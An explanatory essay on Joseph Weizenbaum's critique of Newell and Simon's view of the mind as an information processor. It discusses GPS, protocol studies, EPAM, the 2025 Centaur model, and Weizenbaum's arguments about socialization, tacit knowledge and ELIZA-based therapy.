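# Joseph Weizenbaum's critique of the information-processing view of the human mind

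## Newell and Simon's account of the mind as an information processor

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, most famously in the style of a psychotherapist. In essays of the 1970s and in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he objected to the idea that a human being is the same general kind of information processor as a computer. He argued mainly against Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (later Carnegie-Mellon University), who had developed that idea further than anyone else.

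Newell and Simon's thesis, the information-processing view, is that human thinking consists of operations on symbols held in memory, and that a program can describe and explain it. In their usage, an information-processing system is anything that stores symbol structures and operates on them by rules. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, gives the fullest definition, under the name "physical symbol system". In this definition, symbols are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, and the system can interpret these by carrying out the processes, as a computer does with a stored instruction.

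This definition does not refer to circuits or neurons. Newell and Simon then proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", which implies that anything with general intelligence, including a person, would prove on analysis to be such a system. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis and acknowledged that it could be false.

Among such systems the human being is a rather slow one. Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, an article that shares its title with their 1972 book and draws on the book's final chapter, give the main figures. People do one thing at a time, and each elementary process takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Short-term memory holds about seven symbols. Long-term memory has practically no limit, but storing one new symbol in it takes five or ten seconds. Beyond this, they thought, watching people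 solve problems reveals little about the machinery inside, because an adaptive system takes the shape of its behaviour from the task. (Simon elsewhere compared a person to an ant, whose path is complicated because the ground is.)

### The General Problem Solver

With the RAND Corporation programmer J. C. Shaw, Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It produced its first proof on 9 August 1956, according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, came largely from its designers' introspection. To get better evidence, the three men asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud. In 1957 they began a second program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to match what the students said and wrote. The magazine *Computers and Automation* printed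 their description of it in 1959.

GPS works on problems that someone has stated in terms of objects and operators. An object might be a chess position or a formula of logic. An operator turns one object into another, as a legal move turns one position into the next. GPS compares its current object with the goal object and finds a difference between them. It then selects an operator from a table that lists which operators affect each kind of difference, and tries to apply it. Often the operator cannot be applied to the object as it stands. Changing the object so that the operator applies then becomes a subgoal, which GPS treats as a new problem of the same form. This can continue for many levels.

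Newell, Shaw and Simon called the method means-ends analysis and thought it very common in ordinary life. Their example is a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the parent's current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can change. But the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can use a telephone to tell the shop that one is needed.

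Without limits, a procedure like this could generate subgoals forever. GPS therefore uses a ranking of differences from hard to easy and works on the hard ones first. It also evaluates each subgoal before attempting it, and can reject one that appears no easier than the goal it is meant to help achieve.

In one example from the 1959 description, GPS has to turn R·(~P⊃Q), which means "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q∨P)·R, which means "Q or P, and R".

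| Starting expression | Difference to remove | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R·(~P⊃Q) | Position: R is on the left and belongs on the right | A·B becomes B·A | (~P⊃Q)·R |
| (~P⊃Q)·R | Connective: the left part has ⊃ and needs ∨ | A⊃B becomes ~A∨B | (P∨Q)·R |
| (P∨Q)·R | Position: P and Q are in the wrong order | A∨B becomes B∨A | (Q∨P)·R |

In the middle row, A stands for ~P, so the rule gives "not not P, or Q", and the double negation cancels. GPS moves R first because it ranks any difference in the whole expression above any difference inside a part of it, even though a wrong connective normally counts as harder than a wrong position.

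The three steps took sixteen goals and subgoals, and one of these was a dead end. GPS was looking for a rule that changes connectives, and it first found the one that turns A∨B into ~(~A·~B). That rule applies only to an "or", and the expression had an "if … then". GPS would have had to remove one difference of connective before it could use the rule to remove another, so it rejected the subgoal and took the next rule in the table.

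The program was called "general" because this machinery was separate from any subject matter. Given different objects and operators, the same program proved the trigonometric identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, in 33 goals. But people had to supply the objects, the operators and the ranking of differences for each new field, and in logic they had to supply the table as well. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought it would not be hard to write a program that inferred the table. At the end of their paper in Computers and Automation, they suggested that GPS might be capable of the common-sense thinking that most people rely on in daily life.

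### Testing programs against people

A program can serve as a theory of human thinking only if it solves problems the way people do. Such a program is called a simulation program, whereas a performance program only has to do the job well. Simon and Newell recognized this distinction. They wrote that the Logic Theorist showed that reading, writing, storing, erasing and comparing patterns were *enough* for finding proofs. The program found its harder proofs by searching trees of about 50 branches, where a blind search would have had to examine a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. Whether people find proofs in the same way was a separate question, and Simon and Newell acknowledged that the evidence on it was slender. For later programs, they made it a rule to leave out any process that people are known to lack, such as very fast arithmetic.

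*Human Problem Solving* (1972) records how they tried to answer that question. Its main evidence is the think-aloud protocol, a transcript of what one person says while working on one problem. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, breaks the method into four steps. First, the researcher uses the protocol to identify the person's problem space, meaning how that person represents the situation and the goal, and which moves he or she considers. Second, the researcher translates the protocol, utterance by utterance, into a path through that space. Third, for each kind of move, the researcher looks for what all the points where the person made it have in common, and writes a rule that makes the move whenever those features are present. Newell and Simon called these condition-and-action pairs productions. Finally, the researcher runs the collected rules as a program and compares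 its behaviour with the person's. Ohlsson mentions two measures of the fit: the share of the person's steps that the rules cover, and the number of rules compared with the number of states they have to account for. The second measure matters because a set with a separate rule for every state would explain nothing.

The book applies this approach to chess, proofs in logic, and cryptarithmetic, in which letters stand for digits. The best-known puzzle is DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D is given as 5. The other nine digits can be assigned to the other nine letters in 362,880 ways, yet many people finish in ten minutes. They also fill in the letters in nearly the same order, starting with T, then E and R, then A and L, because some columns leave no choice. In the last column, 5 + 5 makes T zero and carries a one. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again, which is possible only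 if E is 0 or 9, and since T is already 0, E must be 9. Anyone who always turns to the most constrained column can find six letters without guessing, and has little to remember because each digit can be written down as it is found.

Simon and Newell counted this order as evidence that people are serial processors with small short-term memories. It is fairly weak evidence, because the puzzle largely determines the order, and they said that such a protocol mostly reveals the structure of the task. Chess provides stronger evidence. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that players follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, go back to the start, and follow another. A program that keeps a list of all the promising positions and returns to the best of them searches more efficiently, but it needs more short-term memory than people have. Chess does not require players to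 search one line at a time, but their small short-term memory explains why they do.

GPS did not match the students perfectly. In the logic task, it could plan by dropping details, solving the simplified problem and then returning to the full one. The students moved back and forth between abstract and concrete expressions without treating them as separate problems, as GPS did. By 1970 Simon and Newell treated means-ends analysis, which had been central to their theory for a decade, as a special case of heuristic search through a problem space.

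Simon and Newell also reported their critics' complaints that the theory had been tested in detail on only three tasks, all highly structured, and that it explained what people did only after the researcher had worked out the problem space. It did not explain how someone who has never seen such a puzzle comes to think of it as a matter of assigning digits to letters. They admitted that their answers here were "fragmentary and conjectural". But they did not accept that the real thinking is over once a person has a problem space, because a second puzzle of the same kind is not trivial for someone who has solved the first.

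### What Newell and Simon claimed

Newell and Simon treated their programs as theories in themselves. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) held that to explain a piece of behaviour is to give a program of elementary information processes that generates it. Such a program is a narrow theory, since it describes one organism in one class of situations, but it makes exact predictions, for example about which problems the organism will solve and how long each will take. Simon and Newell regarded the requirement that the program run as a guarantee against vague talk about the mind, since a program with a magical instruction in it will not run. In their 1972 book, they concluded that a good theory of a good chess player will play good chess, and that a good theory of how people write novels will write novels.

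Simon never accepted that calling the mind an information processor was a metaphor. In a letter that appears in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he wrote that programs which simulate thought have the same claim to be theories as the differential equations of physics. That comparison supports less than he and Newell believed, because equations can describe a planet's orbit without reproducing it, and someone could likewise accept that a program describes thinking but deny that the computer running it thinks. Newell and Simon held that the computer and the person were two examples of one kind of system, and that if both went through the same processes, both were thinking.

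They had said so early and in public. In an address that Simon gave in 1957 and *Operations Research* published in 1958, they announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". They added that the range of problems open to such machines would, in a visible future, be as wide as the range open to the human mind. The address, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, also contains four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of statements about programs. (The chess prediction was some thirty years out: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.)

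The mathematician Richard Bellman protested that it was irresponsible to apply words like "think" and "create" to machines without carefully stating what the words meant. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". They were therefore not claiming that a machine "thinks" only in some technical or extended sense.

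### Why psychologists took it up

Behaviourists dominated American research on learning and thinking for much of the first half of the twentieth century. They explained behaviour by associations that an organism picks up from its surroundings. As Ohlsson points out, this means they could only say that a person who solves an unfamiliar problem must have acted at random. The Gestalt psychologists insisted that people restructure a problem and suddenly see the answer, but could not explain how the restructuring works. Engineers spoke of a computer's internal states without anyone calling them unscientific, so it became hard to object when psychologists spoke of a person's memory and goals. A running program also gave psychologists a mechanism they could inspect step by step, which neither school had.

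Newell and Simon saw the attraction of simulation firsthand in the summer of 1958, when they taught it to seventeen psychologists and three sociologists at RAND. The participants had three weeks to learn a programming language that the staff privately thought took a semester, and some were still in the workrooms at one in the morning. Not every group got a program to run, but the participants agreed that such languages were a natural way to state psychological theories precisely enough to test.

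Simon and Newell also believed that people resisted explanations of thought partly out of pride. They wrote that many people in the 1950s had treated problem solving as a kind of magic, as though "the preservation of human dignity depended on man's remaining inscrutable to himself".

Many psychologists seem to have adopted Newell and Simon's picture of the mind well before they took up the programming that was meant to test it. By 1970 Simon and Newell placed their approach in the mainstream of experimental psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a much slower acceptance, which they attribute largely to the frustrations of working with early computers. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller had taught at the 1958 course, was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which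 went to debugging and maintenance. Yet when Newell (1972) commented on a symposium of leading experimenters, he found that almost all of their work furthered "a view of man as a processor of information".

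## Weizenbaum's case against Newell and Simon

Weizenbaum accepted that a program can be a theory. In the "Theories and Models" chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that a theory in the form of a program becomes, when run, a model to which the theory applies. Newell and Simon had said that their theory performs the tasks it explains. Weizenbaum understood what they meant, but corrected them because only the running model performs anything. He disagreed with them about what a program must do, besides work, to explain how people think.

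### Programs as theories

Putnam (1978), in *Re*, a commentary on the book, summarises Weizenbaum's position with page references. Set out as an argument, the summary comes to this:

1. To understand something is to know the structure that produces the whole range of possible cases. Exact agreement with the data does not amount to understanding (pages 152, 153 and 159).
2. A program can succeed without any such structure, by means of a patchwork of lists and formulas that covers most of the cases it is likely to meet (page 110).
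3. Therefore the success of a program does not show that its author has a theory of what it does.

Putnam uses the sea to illustrate the idea of structure. Physicists neither have nor need a model of any particular wave, because they know the laws that generate all possible waves. A patchwork program is more like a student who passes an exam by cramming overnight.

Most people would accept the conclusion for a performance program, but Weizenbaum's argument also covers simulation programs. Putnam notes that many of these fail just as badly as any other patchwork program when a problem falls outside their usual range.

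Weizenbaum wrote that most large programs consist of rules of thumb and ad hoc additions that seem to work in the situations their programmers foresaw. He gave his own ELIZA as one example and GPS as another, whatever Newell and Simon claimed for it. According to Putnam, he also judged more broadly that computer models had contributed little to psychology or even to problem solving (page 229), and that they had succeeded only where a solid theory already existed (pages 160 and 231–232).

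The comparison of GPS with ELIZA is too harsh. ELIZA picked out keywords and turned the user's sentences around, and it was not based on any general idea of how conversation works. GPS was based on a general idea, means-ends analysis, which can be stated in a sentence and which worked in both logic and trigonometry. The patchwork was in what people had to supply for each new field, such as the ranking of differences. GPS showed that one method can solve several kinds of problem once somebody has described them in the right terms, but not how people arrive at such descriptions, which is a large part of what a theory of human thinking would have to explain.

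The argument is weaker against the protocol studies. Newell and Simon compared the program's steps with what people said while working, rather than inferring from the program's success that people think like it. Agreement between the two is evidence that success alone cannot provide. But a researcher who writes rules to fit one person's transcript may end up with rules that fit nothing else, which would be another kind of patchwork. Comparing the number of rules with the number of steps they cover, as Ohlsson describes, only partly guards against this. A better safeguard would be to use the rules to predict what the same person does on a new problem.

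Newell knew how hard such prediction is. He wrote that to predict what a person will do, a psychologist has to know which method the person is using, and has to work this out from the person's goals, the structure of the task and the fixed properties of the person's mental machinery. Newell also warned against averaging over people who use different methods. If each person learns something suddenly but at a different moment, the average is a smooth curve of gradual learning that describes none of them.

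Some philosophers have denied that a program can be a theory. Rapaport (2010), in *Are Computer Programs Scientific Theories?*, names James Moor and Paul Thagard, who argued that a theory is either a set of statements or a mathematical model of one, and that a program is neither. On the other side he lists Simon and Newell, Philip Johnson-Laird and Zenon Pylyshyn, who saw a programming language as another language for writing theories, with the advantage that the author has to fill in every detail. But some of those details are there only because the computer needs them, and nobody believes they are true of people, so someone has to say which parts of the program are the theory.

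This is easy to do for at least one of Simon's programs. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) describes EPAM, a simulation of how people memorise lists of nonsense syllables. Edward Feigenbaum began it in a 1959 dissertation and developed it with Simon. EPAM works with "chunks", the largest familiar pieces of whatever a person is learning, so QUV is three chunks and CAT is one. Its main assumption is that storing a chunk in long-term memory always takes about eight seconds. This explains why people learn unrelated short words in about a third of the time they need for the least meaningful syllables. Nearly all of EPAM's numerical predictions about familiarity, meaning and similarity also follow from this assumption.

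By Weizenbaum's own standard that is a theory, and a reader can understand it without seeing the code. It also counts against his claim that computer models had contributed little to psychology, though less strongly because psychologists had measured the constant without a program. Simon found much the same constant in experiments that Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885, and he credited the psychologist B. R. Bugelski with first establishing it in print. EPAM added an explanation of why the time varies with the material.

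Programs also help by exposing what a theory leaves out. Weizenbaum granted that programming is, in Putnam's paraphrase of page 108, "a merciless critic" even when the programmer lacks deep understanding. Newell applied this kind of criticism to Simon's own work. William Chase and Simon had shown that chess masters recognise familiar patterns of pieces. Newell objected that this did not yet explain why masters play better, and that somebody would have to build a program containing such patterns and see whether it played as the theory required.

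### Centaur

The question of whether a successful program explains anything came up again in 2025 over Centaur, a program built in an entirely different way. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained a large language model on the results of 160 psychology experiments, written out in ordinary language. The data covered more than ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. They presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. It predicts what a participant will do on each trial, and by its critics' count it does so better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

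Weizenbaum did not live to discuss a model of this kind, so we can't know what he would have thought of it, but he did worry about prediction without theory. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* quotes a 1972 essay in which Weizenbaum complained that a machine's output can leave people with no theory to agree or disagree with.

Centaur's critics make a similar complaint. *Centaur: A model without a theory* grants that the collection of experiments is valuable, but objects that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition, which Newell and Simon's simulations were supposed to respect. Simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, therefore make it behave in wildly implausible ways. The critics add that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". Even if Centaur passed such tests, they would not be satisfied, because it would still be unclear what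 psychologists had learned.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports a reanalysis by another group that separated the information about the task from the record of a participant's earlier choices. Much of Centaur's advantage came from the earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the left-hand key several times in a row may well press it again, whatever the question is, and a model can use that habit to predict the next choice without representing anything about how the person understands the task. This is the most damaging of the three criticisms because it gives a specific reason why good predictions could come from something other than the thinking that the experiments were designed to study. In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, O'Grady (2025) reported that other cognitive scientists told *Science*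 magazine that Centaur does not accurately mimic human mental processes.

Binz and colleagues gave a partial answer in the original paper. For one experiment, in which people chose between options with positive and negative ratings, they asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices in words, and they turned its explanation into a formal model. Then they searched for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formal model did not, and revised the formal model to account for them. The revised model predicted the choices as well as Centaur did, and people could read it.

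If this work produced a theory, it is that small model. Centaur showed how much of the participants' behaviour was predictable, and so how much the small model still had to account for. A program that explains nothing by itself can be useful in this way, and Weizenbaum's argument does not rule that out.

### The ant and the lamppost

A year before the book appeared, Weizenbaum attacked Simon's comparison of people to ants in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1975), an essay in *Partisan Review*. He treated the comparison as one of the clearest cases of scientists simplifying reality and then taking the simplified picture for the whole.

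Simon's passage begins with an ant crossing a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the irregularity comes from the dunes and pebbles. An automaton of the same size, with a few rules such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around obstacles, might leave a similar track. The ant's cells are complicated, but Simon thought that the microscopic details of its inner environment, meaning its material and internal organisation, might have little to do with where it walks. He then replaced "ant" with "man", writing that "a man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple" and that the apparent complexity of a man's behaviour over time largely reflects the complexity of his surroundings.

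Weizenbaum protested that "with a single stroke of the pen" Simon had turned a claim that an ant's cells hardly affect its path into a claim that everything inside a human being hardly affects what the person does.

He used an old joke to explain how a scientist could come to believe this. A policeman finds a drunk on his knees under a lamppost, looking for his keys. The drunk says that he lost them "over there", in the dark, but is searching here because the light is better. Weizenbaum thought scientists had to work this way. They have to leave things out, and they can find only what their methods reveal, though now and then they discover a way to see more. He thought it useless to blame them for that, but he did blame them for forgetting that they had left things out, and for concluding that whatever their methods miss is less real than what they find.

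His argument against Simon applies this to the evidence:

1. Simon's hypothesis implies, among other things, that the inner environment of the whole man is irrelevant to his behaviour.
2. An honest test would look for cases that could refute it, such as a person in grief or in the middle of a profound religious experience.
3. Simon's evidence comes from puzzles, memorising, visual perception and similar tasks in the psychological laboratory, where questions about values or subjective experience cannot arise.
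4. Therefore Simon and his colleagues will never come across anything that they would count as refuting the hypothesis.

### What Simon had written

Weizenbaum's quotation leaves out a qualification. It goes straight from the sentences about man to "I myself believe that the hypothesis holds even for the whole man", and ends the sentence there. In the 1981 edition of Simon's book, where the chapter is called *The Psychology of Thinking*, the sentence goes on to say that it may be more prudent to begin with cognition alone. Just before it, Simon says he wants to hedge his bets "a little" by setting aside the whole man, "fully equipped with glands and viscera", and discussing only "thinking man". Weizenbaum was quoting the first edition, of 1969, but the word "even" in his quotation would make little sense unless Simon had made a similar distinction there. The 1996 edition keeps the qualification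 but changes "man" to "human beings" and "person".

The cut makes Simon look more careless than he was. He offered laboratory evidence about thinking to support a claim about thinking, which grief would not have tested. But Simon did also state a belief about the whole man, and Weizenbaum was entitled to attack it. The support for that belief in the 1981 chapter is a footnote to two of Simon's 1967 papers, one on emotion and motivation and one on perception. In the footnote, Simon concedes that both areas would seem to require more detail about physiology than thinking does. By 1996 he had removed the concession and added a reference to a later paper on attention and motivation.

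Weizenbaum also overstated the hypothesis. Simon wrote that the *microscopic details* of the inner environment may be *largely* irrelevant, and most of his chapter is about the few inner properties that do show in behaviour, chiefly a small short-term memory and slow storage in long-term memory. The two men agreed about the microscopic details. Weizenbaum says in his 1976 book, in a passage included in the quotation collection *Joseph Weizenbaum*, that a microanalysis of the brain would be no more useful for understanding thought than tracing the pulses in a computer. When he spoke of the inner environment of the whole man, he meant values and subjective experience, which Simon had not mentioned in his phrase about cells and molecules.

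Weizenbaum was also wrong that experiments could never have refuted Simon. He quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that scientists, like believers in magic, keep a reserve of hypotheses for explaining away awkward facts. Chess provides a test of this charge. Masters who see a position from a real game for five seconds can put back twenty or more pieces almost without error, which looks impossible for anyone whose short-term memory holds seven items. Simon replied that they remember familiar groups of pieces, each as a single chunk. That could be an excuse of the kind Polanyi described, but it could have been proved wrong, because it implies that masters should lose their advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Adriaan de Groot and others found that they lose nearly all of it. In 1996 Simon added that experts can store a new item in a second or two, instead of eight, when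 it fits a template they already have. This comes closer to what Polanyi described, since it relaxes the limit for the people who seemed to exceed it.

Linguistics posed a greater danger to the hypothesis. If children are born with elaborate machinery that serves only language, then people are not simple inside. Simon discussed this possibility but favoured the view that language draws on the same machinery as the rest of thought. His evidence was thin. In the summary Weizenbaum quoted, Simon counted the behaviour of human subjects in language tasks as strong support, but the 1996 chapter's main examples are two computer programs. One used pictures to choose between the possible meanings of an ambiguous sentence. Simon's own example of such a sentence is "I saw the man on the hill with the telescope", where a picture would show who has the telescope. The other learned to produce sentences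 that describe pictures. The two programs show that a machine with the right kind of memory can do such things, which is the same sort of evidence the Logic Theorist gave about finding proofs.

Simon's other qualification is a bigger problem for him than the one Weizenbaum left out. Because people store so much in memory, Simon proposed to treat memory less as part of the person than as part of the environment to which the person adapts. He accepted that where behaviour depends on learned techniques, knowledge of it is therefore sociological rather than psychological. But much of what makes people complicated is what they have learned and lived through. A widow's grief draws on decades of memories of her husband, and on Simon's view all of that complexity belongs to her environment. Psychologists could study her as closely as Weizenbaum wished and still find nothing that contradicted Simon's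 hypothesis, unless they found that the machinery of emotion is itself complicated, a possibility Simon allowed in his 1981 footnote.

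## Weizenbaum's case against the computer as a model of the person

Weizenbaum also argued against the claim that a human being can be understood as a computer, which is broader than Newell and Simon's theory of problem solving. But he wrote on page 210 of *Computer Power and Human Reason* that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could reach, at least in principle. A few pages earlier, he had warned against calling something impossible for computers merely because nobody yet knows how to do it. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted both remarks to McCarthy, a fellow computer scientist whose hostile review had overlooked them.

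Weizenbaum thought it was a mistake to rest the case for human beings on what computers cannot do. He criticised the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for doing so in the book's introduction, which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted. Weizenbaum agreed that computers could not imitate a person in every respect, but he wrote that even if they could, people would still need to ask what the computer meant for their own place in the world. He gave a further reason in a 1998 interview, the year after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, published in English in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* (Pörksen, 2023). He said that people who take comfort from the failures of machines have made the machine the measure of the human being, and that human dignity does not depend on how well a computer plays chess.

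Weizenbaum also granted that people process information, but he wrote that they do not necessarily do so as computers do, and that "computers and men are not species of the same genus" (page 203, quoted in Today in Science History's *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes*). Newell and Simon held that they were. Weizenbaum could not refute their view by definition alone, because a broad enough definition of "information processor" covers both people and computers, just as "vehicle" covers both a bicycle and a ship. He had to show that people and computers differ in some way that matters more than what they share.

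### An alien intelligence

His main attempt to show this concerns what he called socialization, the way a being gains its knowledge from its experience of the world. As he restated it for McCarthy, the argument runs:

1. A computer might be socialized, in the sense that it could learn from experience.
2. Its socialization must necessarily differ from that of a human being.
3. Therefore its intelligence must always be alien to human intelligence "with respect to a certain range of human affairs" (page 213).

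Weizenbaum's conclusion is limited to matters that people understand through having bodies, growing up and living with others. It does not cover chemistry, for instance, and in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) had said that the program Dendral commanded more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates. He considered the difference between a child's upbringing and a machine's so obvious that, in a passage quoted in a later *Preface*, he called the very question "ludicrous, if indeed not obscene". The difference is obvious, but what follows from it is much less obvious.

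In 1998 Weizenbaum argued to Pörksen that every human being is the result of an individual history and is therefore a special case. A machine that moved and looked like a person, he said, would have a different history, so it would never be a human being. This argument proves too much, because differences in history also separate every person from every other. Weizenbaum, who fled Berlin at thirteen, had a different history from anyone who grew up in Detroit, but his intelligence was not alien to theirs. To separate people from machines, he needs to identify experiences that all or nearly all people share and that no machine could have.

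Some understanding may plausibly depend on experiences such as having been a helpless infant, being ill, and knowing that one will die. But if a machine lacks that understanding only because it has not lived through such things, it differs from a person in experience. It would differ in kind only if no machine could live through them, whatever its body and however people brought it up. Weizenbaum wrote "necessarily" and "always", which commits him to a difference in kind, but the argument from upbringing supports only a difference in experience.

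The geneticist Joshua Lederberg accepted the weaker claim. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, which he wrote for the *New York Times* in 1976, dismissed most of the book's arguments about the limits of computers as statements of personal faith. But he agreed that compassion and judgment rest on a lifetime's experience of being human, "of having shared love". He considered it "unlikely and undesirable", rather than impossible, that anyone would offer machines that experience.

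Machines may also learn about human life at second hand. *The Limits of Computation* compares ELIZA with ChatGPT, a program trained on an enormous quantity of human writing. Such a program can learn much about illness, childhood and grief from what people have written, without having been through any of them. Similarly, a doctor who has never given birth can know more about childbirth than most mothers do. Weizenbaum could reply that the doctor has at least been in pain and afraid, and can build on that. This seems right, but it makes a machine's alienness a matter of degree, and one would have to look at what the machine gets wrong to determine how alien it is.

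Weizenbaum's moral conclusion holds even if the computer makes no mistakes. Computers can make psychiatric judgments, he wrote on page 227, and may even reach correct ones, but always on grounds that no human being should accept. He questioned whether an alien intelligence has the right to decide, much as a defendant might object to a judge who has never been free to commit a crime, even if the verdict is right.

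### Knowledge that people cannot state

Weizenbaum also held that people know things they cannot put into words and therefore cannot write into a program. Near the end of the book he describes how he and his wife stood over their sleeping children and spoke to each other without words. He then cites the playwright Eugène Ionesco, who wrote in his diary that words can say many things but not the living truth. According to Putnam, who refers to page 197, Weizenbaum saw no sign that even ordinary speech could be reduced to formal rules.

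Weizenbaum drew support from research on the two halves of the brain. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and others studied epileptic patients in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the hemispheres. They found that the left hemisphere usually controls speech, while the right is better at some tasks involving shapes and space. Popular writers went further and attributed logic to the left hemisphere and intuition to the right. Weizenbaum adopted this broader picture, in which part of every human mind thinks in a way that the verbal, logical part cannot express. If that is correct, a computer, which follows explicit rules, resembles only the logical part of the mind.

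Lederberg objected that Weizenbaum seemed to have persuaded himself that "contemporary speculations are proven realities". He warned that scientists knew even less about how the brain organises the intellect than Weizenbaum supposed. The objection is strong because Weizenbaum had said much the same himself. In a passage from the book included in the collection *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he calls our ignorance of brain function "so very nearly total" that we could not even begin to frame suitable research strategies. He therefore cannot rest much on claims about what each half of the brain does.

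People can do things they cannot explain, such as recognise a face, and the argument does not need the brain research to show this. But this is not enough, because a skill may still follow rules that the person cannot state, and a machine may still be able to perform it. In 1972 Weizenbaum himself pointed out that a physicist can write differential equations that anyone riding a bicycle must satisfy, though no physicist thinks the rider knows them. He used the example to explain the work of the linguists Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle, who proposed rules of language that speakers follow without being able to state them. He added that a machine might ride quite well on a rule of thumb, such as shifting its weight to the left when it detects that it is tipping that way.

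A machine can also sometimes have a skill without anyone first stating the rules. Lederberg thought that programs for the hardest problems would have to grow from a starting point, because nobody could write them out in detail. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, is roughly this sort of program, since its makers never wrote down how people choose. Lederberg agreed with Weizenbaum that such a program might solve a problem without giving anyone an explanation of it. That is a reason to doubt that the program amounts to a theory, but not a reason to doubt that a computer can have the skill.

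Weizenbaum is right that being told about love is not the same as loving someone, and that no description of the scene by the children's bed could put a reader there. But good theories have the same limit. A complete account of thirst would not make its reader thirsty, and nobody would call it mistaken for that reason. When Weizenbaum also suggested that the human mind is fundamentally beyond comprehension, Lederberg called this obscurantism. He recalled that biologists had once believed chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce, and thought this belief had delayed the understanding of DNA, which turned out to be remarkably simple.

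### What the metaphor does to people

Weizenbaum worried at least as much about what happens to people who believe they are like computers as about whether the belief is true. In the book's preface he wrote that we have "made the world too much into a computer", and that we began to do so long before there were electronic computers. On his account, computers strengthened a much older tendency for people to see themselves as mechanisms. In a passage quoted in *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), he wrote that once the computer metaphor has spread through everyday thought, people see every problem as a technical one. His example was political conflicts, such as those between races or between governments and the governed. He thought people had come to regard these as failures of communication that experts in handling information could repair, and so no longer saw that the two sides might want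 incompatible things.

Weizenbaum's evidence began with three reactions to ELIZA that had shocked him, which he described in the introduction that Computers and People reprinted. First, some psychiatrists believed that the program could grow into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy. Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote that a computer might treat several hundred patients an hour, and they described the human therapist as "an information processor and decision maker with a set of decision rules". The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of terminals like telephone booths, at a few dollars a session. Second, users became attached to the program very quickly. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight, people accused him of spying on their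 most intimate thoughts. Finally, many people took ELIZA for a general solution to the problem of making computers understand language. He had argued in print that no general solution exists, even in people, because understanding depends on a context that speakers only partly share.

Colby's remark describes a person as a machine, whereas the secretary treated a machine as a person. Weizenbaum connected the two by arguing that most people do not know how a computer works, so they explain what it does by comparing it to their own thinking, the only comparison available to them. In his 1972 essay he had argued that if a computer understands language at all, even in a narrow field, people are tempted to believe that it has captured something of the essence of man. People who reason in both ways will first suppose that the machine thinks as they do, and then conclude that they are machines too.

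This route is plausible, but Weizenbaum does not show that ELIZA's users followed it to the end. Colby might have thought of therapists as rule-followers even if he had never seen the program. If the metaphor is older than the computer, as Weizenbaum says, it is hard to tell how much of Colby's outlook came from computers.

Weizenbaum had two objections to machine psychotherapy. First, he had thought it essential that a therapist take part in the patient's experience and understand it through empathy, which a program cannot do. The second, which he called his basic objection in his reply to McCarthy, concerned the patient's self-image. He wrote that a surgeon has to treat a patient as an object while cutting but should not forget that the patient is a whole person, and that the patient must never be led to regard himself as a mere object. He feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces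 just this kind of self-image". If so, it could not cure anyone in a full sense of the word. He compared it to prefrontal lobotomy, which also "cures" certain disorders but harms the patient in other ways.

Lederberg thought research should settle whether ELIZA's users were confused or whether some found it useful while knowing perfectly well that they were talking to themselves. He also asked whether trials could show that such a program helped patients. In therapy the patient has to do most of the work, and he thought a machine might assist with that much as a book does. He was sceptical about computer therapy but would not rule it out on the strength of anecdotes. The anecdotes also do not show that the harm Weizenbaum feared necessarily follows. A woman who asks for privacy with a program seems to feel that she has something personal to say, which hardly suggests that she has come to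 regard herself as an object. To show that harm, Weizenbaum would have needed evidence of how patients thought of themselves before and after treatment, and he gave none.

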